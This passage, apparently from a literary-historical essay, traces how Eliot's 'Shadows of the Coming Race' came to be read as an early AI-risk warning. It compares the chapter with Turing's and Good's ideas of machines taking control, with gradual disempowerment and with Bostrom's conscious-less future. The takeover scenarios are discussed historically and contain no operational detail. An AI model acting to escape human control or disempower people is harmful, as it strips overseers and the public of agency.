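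Brilmyer quotes, for another purpose, two private texts in which Eliot gives her own views. In a letter of 1870, she describes trying to take pleasure in the thought of sunshine after her death. She was learning to accept her own absence, which is very different from wanting a planet where nobody sees the sunshine. In a notebook passage from around 1874, she writes that a being like man, with his particular shape, senses and wants, must be limited by them "in all his invention". This is closer to the view of Trost, who calls machines extensions of the human body, than to that of Theophrastus, who expects each invention to do more than its inventor foresaw.

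Neither text concerns self-reproducing machines, so they can't settle whether Eliot shared the wish Buzard suspects, but they make it unlikely. The scorn for human self-importance may well be hers, since she could laugh at people for overrating themselves without wanting to be rid of them.

### Why it is not the last chapter

"Shadows" was the last chapter in the final page proofs, now at the University of Texas. Brilmyer reports that neither Eliot nor her editor commented in the proofs on moving it ahead of "The Modern Hep! Hep! Hep!". Henry suggests that Eliot may have backed away from the radical implications of ending on "Shadows". She also thinks the chapter leaves Theophrastus in fragments and that "The Modern Hep! Hep! Hep!" puts him back together as a member of a community.

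Small finds a reason in the argument of the two pieces. In the closing essay Eliot opposes the idea that humanity is heading towards a single universal culture. She argues that people's attachments to their own languages, creeds and customs have a value that no such scheme should override. On Small's account, "Shadows" prepares for this by showing how easily people project their hopes and fears onto the future. Readers who have just seen Theophrastus and Trost do this will be warier of grand forecasts, including the hopeful ones Eliot goes on to oppose.

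Small and Henry disagree about who is speaking by then. Small thinks Theophrastus disappears between the two chapters, while Henry thinks he is restored. Both infer Eliot's reasons from the effect of the new order, and Small admits that Eliot could have done it the other way round. The ending of "Shadows" is also a difficulty for Henry's first suggestion, because the original order would not have given Eliot's last book a very radical ending. It would have closed with Theophrastus taking back his premises and joking about a man hurrying to catch a train.

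### Machines that write

In 1984 Sally Shuttleworth gave *Impressions* two pages in a book on Eliot and science, and found no radical social or psychological vision in it. Forty years later she wrote a whole essay on "Shadows", *George Eliot among the Machines*, about the real instruments behind the chapter. According to Jessica Thomas's 2024 review of *Victorian Automata*, the collection which includes the essay, Shuttleworth portrays Eliot as fascinated by instruments that could explore "a world beyond the human senses", but also fearful for her future as an author once machines could make "their own transcriptions of everyday life".

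Everyday life was Eliot's subject, so on this reading she had a personal reason to be uneasy about a needle that records what people do. Small sees a different worry about authorship in the chapter. She compares the machine that no longer needs its maker to a book that outlives its author and is altered by other people. Earlier in *Impressions*, Theophrastus complains of a London stage on which Socrates dies making cockney puns. Small grants that Eliot never makes the comparison with machines explicit. Shuttleworth's suggestion has the advantage of starting from apparatus that Eliot could have seen in use, though it too depends on inference about what she felt.

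Louetta Hurst reconsiders Eliot's all-knowing narrators in *The Human Intelligence of George Eliot's Omniscient Narration* (2025), now that software can quickly produce original and entertaining novels. She asks how much human authorship matters, if at all.

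## How the chapter became an early warning about AI

Writers on AI came to "Shadows" late. When John Fuerst compared Eliot with Butler in 1981, he credited her with foreseeing a technology, the digital computer. The claim that the chapter is an early statement of the modern worry about AI took shape around 2020 and has spread mainly through blogs and an online forum.

The usual history of that worry leaves out Eliot. It runs from Butler to the mathematician Alan Turing, who cited *Erewhon* in 1951, and from Turing to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with him as a codebreaker in the Second World War. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the idea of artificial superintelligence back "at least" to Good and Turing. George Dyson took the title of his 1997 history, *Darwin among the Machines*, from Butler's first letter on the subject. An article on Gizmodo calls Good's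 argument "a simple and elegant proof" and says writers on AI rarely leave it out.

### Who calls it a warning

In *Babbage Meets Darwin*, part of their 2020 history of self-reproducing machines, Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin name Butler, Marshall and Eliot as three authors who, in the twenty years after Asa Gray's review of Darwin, wrote at length about machines that reproduce and evolve. They don't treat Eliot as the most important of the three. They trace Butler's fear of bodily decay into the twentieth century, where the physicist J. D. Bernal took it up in 1929.

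Taylor and Dorin introduce Theophrastus correctly, as an imaginary scholar, but a paragraph later they attribute the narrator's fears to a woman ("she fears"). Theophrastus is a bachelor, so "she" seems to mean Eliot. They also find in the chapter a fear that scientists are working with "a blinkered view" of the long-term consequences. The closest passage is Theophrastus's remark that each new structure "brings into play more conditions than its inventor foresaw". He is explaining how a self-reproducing machine might arise by accident, and he doesn't blame anyone for failing to look ahead. Taylor and Dorin quote the passage about the silent planet and then the line about premises flying in the air, but they stop before "Nobody really holds them."

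Peter Levine, who writes about civic life, makes a similar cut in his blog post *Victorians warn us about AI*, where he credits the writer Harry Law with pointing him to Eliot. Levine ends his quotation of the long speech with the silence that nobody is there to enjoy. The next word in the chapter is Trost's "Absurd!", but Levine doesn't mention Trost. He first attributes the vision to Eliot's "first-person narrator", but by the end he says that Eliot herself "posited" human extinction.

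Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI discuss it, had a better chance of noticing the joke, because two posts there reprint the whole chapter. The earlier one, *Shadows Of The Coming Race (1879)*, calls it remarkable "in its prescience of current AI debates", especially on how long machines will stay our servants. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that Eliot was mostly echoing and expanding on *Erewhon*. Another reader found the text so modern that they searched for a couple of passages online to check that it was real.

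This second reader was impressed partly by Trost, whose sneer that Theophrastus has never "understood the action of any delicate machine" reminded them of people who say that anyone who had actually trained an AI model would stop worrying. That resemblance supports Small's view that Eliot predicted the debate better than she predicted the machines. The reader also thought it odd that neither Eliot nor, apparently, anyone else at the time had imagined machines running the factories and mines that produce more machines. Butler had come close in *Erewhon*, where he treats the whole system that builds a steam engine as the engine's means of reproduction.

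A reply to a Spanish translator in the same thread shows how easily readers can take a joke in the chapter for a forecast. The translator had asked what Theophrastus means when an electric discharge in the parliament of machines moves the "Estimates" and then the "Funds", which "with a vain analogy we sometimes speak of as 'sensitive.'" The reply took the Funds to be government accounts and pictured machines adjusting budgets with "superhuman rapidity and precision". But to Victorians "the Funds" usually meant government stock, whose price was sensitive to political news. Theophrastus seems to mean only that a market can react to news without feeling anything.

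*AI Doomerism in 1879* (Gross, 2025) made the claim most directly. David Gross was reading *Impressions*, which he found "a snoozer" compared with the novels, when chapter 17 surprised him by "how well it anticipated modern AI doomerism", a nickname for the belief that AI will probably end in catastrophe. He carefully attributes the worries to Theophrastus and lists them, in order, as the loss of paid work, the loss of intellectual work, machines that maintain themselves, and the end of humanity and of consciousness. The first item goes slightly beyond the text, since Theophrastus never mentions wages.

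### Can a fear from 1879 be about deep learning?

The first long argument under Gross's post was about what it would mean if he were right. One commenter saw a tension between the claim that Victorians anticipated AI risk and the claim that worry about it rests on a technical understanding of deep learning, the method used to train the large neural networks behind today's AI. If someone could state the core of the fear in 1879, the commenter argued, it can't depend in any deep way on facts that nobody knew until recently. The commenter suggested that the fear might come from a general feeling that artificial life is bad and biological life is good.

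The first reply in *AI Doomerism in 1879* used an analogy with flight. Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, but the Wright brothers' confidence in their own aeroplane could still have rested on technical details. On this view, the old reasons suggest that the danger is possible, and evidence from real systems then gives reason to think it more or less likely.

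The sceptic answered that "doomerism" means thinking catastrophe is probable, and that almost anyone could accept that it is possible. The sceptic later gave the example that if arguments available in the nineteenth century justify a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the behaviour of deep learning raises this to 95 per cent, then deep learning is the main source of the worry. But if the old arguments alone had already convinced someone that the chance was 95 per cent, deep learning has little to do with it.

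The arithmetic supports the sceptic's distinction. Going from 5 to 95 per cent means going from odds of 19 to 1 against to 19 to 1 in favour, so the new evidence would have to multiply the odds by 361. For somebody who started at 50 per cent, it would only have to multiply them by 19. Two people can therefore reach the same final number for quite different reasons.

But another commenter explained how old reasons and new evidence could be combined. The chance of an AI catastrophe soon depends on how likely very powerful AI is to arrive soon, and how likely it is to go badly if it does. Technical progress could raise the first probability, while the second rests on much older arguments. Someone can then become far more worried by watching benchmark scores rise, without learning anything new about why powerful machines would be dangerous. I think this answers the charge of inconsistency, though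 it leaves open whether the old arguments are any good.

Others pointed out that the sceptic's reasoning works equally well against optimists. People in the nineteenth century also said that machines were tools and would always be subservient to man, so modern confidence in AI could be an old intuition restated in technical terms. Trost says almost exactly this in the chapter they were discussing. One commenter answered the suggestion that the fear is really a dislike of artificial life by saying that intelligent aliens would be dangerous for much the same reasons. Eliot's title supports this reply, since it alludes to Bulwer-Lytton's "The Coming Race", in which the race is made of flesh and blood.

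Most participants in the thread assumed that the chapter contains the modern argument. Theophrastus does go from saying the outcome is possible to saying it is probable, the step the sceptic objected to, but he expects the worst for different reasons than Turing and Good did.

### Beside Turing and Good

Turing (1951) gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* as a talk on The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that people could build machines that think and learn. He said such machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage we should expect them "to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

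Good's argument is more exact. In a 1965 paper, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

Turing and Good imagined machines that would surpass us by outthinking us. Theophrastus's machines also do our work better than we do, but they displace us without needing to think, because they can feed, repair and reproduce themselves while we decline.

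Theophrastus describes about half of Good's feedback loop. He says that each invention "casts a new light along the pathway of discovery", so invention leads to more invention, but his inventors are human. His machines improve by evolving, and none designs its successor. The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to Good's idea in a remark that Muehlhauser (2012) included in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. Von Neumann thought that making automata could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself.

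Change in "Shadows" is gradual, and Theophrastus looks ahead "a thousand years or so". Turing was hardly more precise in another 1951 broadcast, which Wilks quotes. He said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium. Good made the danger urgent by judging it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century.

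Much of the modern worry about AI concerns machines whose aims conflict with ours, but Theophrastus's machines have no aims. One member of their parliament discharges a current at another machine "entirely without animosity". This may remind readers of the argument, now common among writers on AI risk, that a machine needn't hate us to destroy us if it wants our resources for something else, though the machine in this scene doesn't want anything and isn't attacking people. Turing doesn't describe a conflict of aims in his lecture either. The idea is clearest in Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled things. "The important thing", he added, would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

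Eliot's narrator, Theophrastus, never offers a remedy. Turing mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments", though he thought we would feel greatly humbled even if it worked. In a later paper, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention we need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Turing comes surprisingly close to Eliot on what happens to people. He expected intellectuals to oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs, and he thought they would probably be mistaken, because there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. This is Trost's point about aeons of new study. But Turing expected so much work because the machines would soon be far ahead of us, which is closer to Theophrastus's picture of clever people wearing out their nerves trying to follow them. Turing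 did not say that humanity would die out. Good thought that it might, but he opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Turing and Good were also mostly serious. Turing called his theory heretical and enjoyed provoking his listeners, but he told them in the other broadcast that the danger "can give us anxiety". Good gave a probability and a date. Theophrastus, by contrast, says that nobody holds his premises. Still, Turing made serious use of another author's joke. He took his picture of machines in control from *Erewhon*, although Butler had disowned the theory behind it.

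### Idle people and a silent planet

Two parts of Theophrastus's forecast have closer counterparts in recent work than in Turing or Good. The first is the slow decline of people whom nobody needs. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any machine seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after human interests, and people have less power to make them do so.

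Trost feels safe because machines "depend upon us", and Theophrastus asks what happens when they no longer do. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the same kind of dependence, but in their account people could stay healthy and clever and still lose their influence. Theophrastus expects bodies and minds to waste away from disuse, and he doesn't discuss who would own the machines or whom the government would answer to.

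Levine uses the chapter to raise a worry that lies somewhere between these. He calls extinction by AI "speculative" and thinks the urgent threat is that AI will guide our lives for us. To explain the harm, he cites *On Liberty* (1859), where John Stuart Mill imagines automatons that build houses, fight battles, try cases and even say prayers. Mill thought that replacing even the imperfect people of his own day with them would be a considerable loss, since part of the value of a life lies in using one's own judgment. This gives a reason to object to idleness even if nobody's health suffers. It also challenges Trost's assumption that people freed from drudgery will choose to think.

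The second part is a planet without conscious beings. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a future in which competition produces an enormously advanced society with no conscious members, which he calls "a Disneyland without children". This closely resembles Theophrastus's world of "mute orations" and "mute discussions", and the reasoning is also very similar, because in both cases consciousness disappears if it doesn't help its owners compete. Bostrom regards this outcome as a disaster because nobody would be left to benefit from the wealth, whereas Theophrastus counts the end of "screaming consciousnesses" as an "immense advantage". Modern readers who quote the passage as a warning therefore have to add the horror themselves or read Theophrastus's approval as Eliot's irony.

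### Did anyone in AI learn it from Eliot?

No known evidence connects the chapter with Turing or Good. Turing's remark about the work of understanding the machines is the best reason to wonder whether he knew the chapter, because it is so like Trost's. But Turing named Butler when he borrowed from him, and he didn't name Eliot. The idea is also a natural reply to the fear that machines will leave clever people with nothing to do, so the likeness may be as accidental as the one between Trost's views and Butler's New Zealand articles.

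How recent readers found the chapter suggests that it had little influence on later AI research either. Gross found it while reading a book that bored him, the earlier LessWrong poster "came across" it, and Levine heard of it from Law. One commenter thanked the earlier poster and said they didn't know when they would have seen it otherwise. These readers already knew the arguments about AI and recognized them in Eliot.
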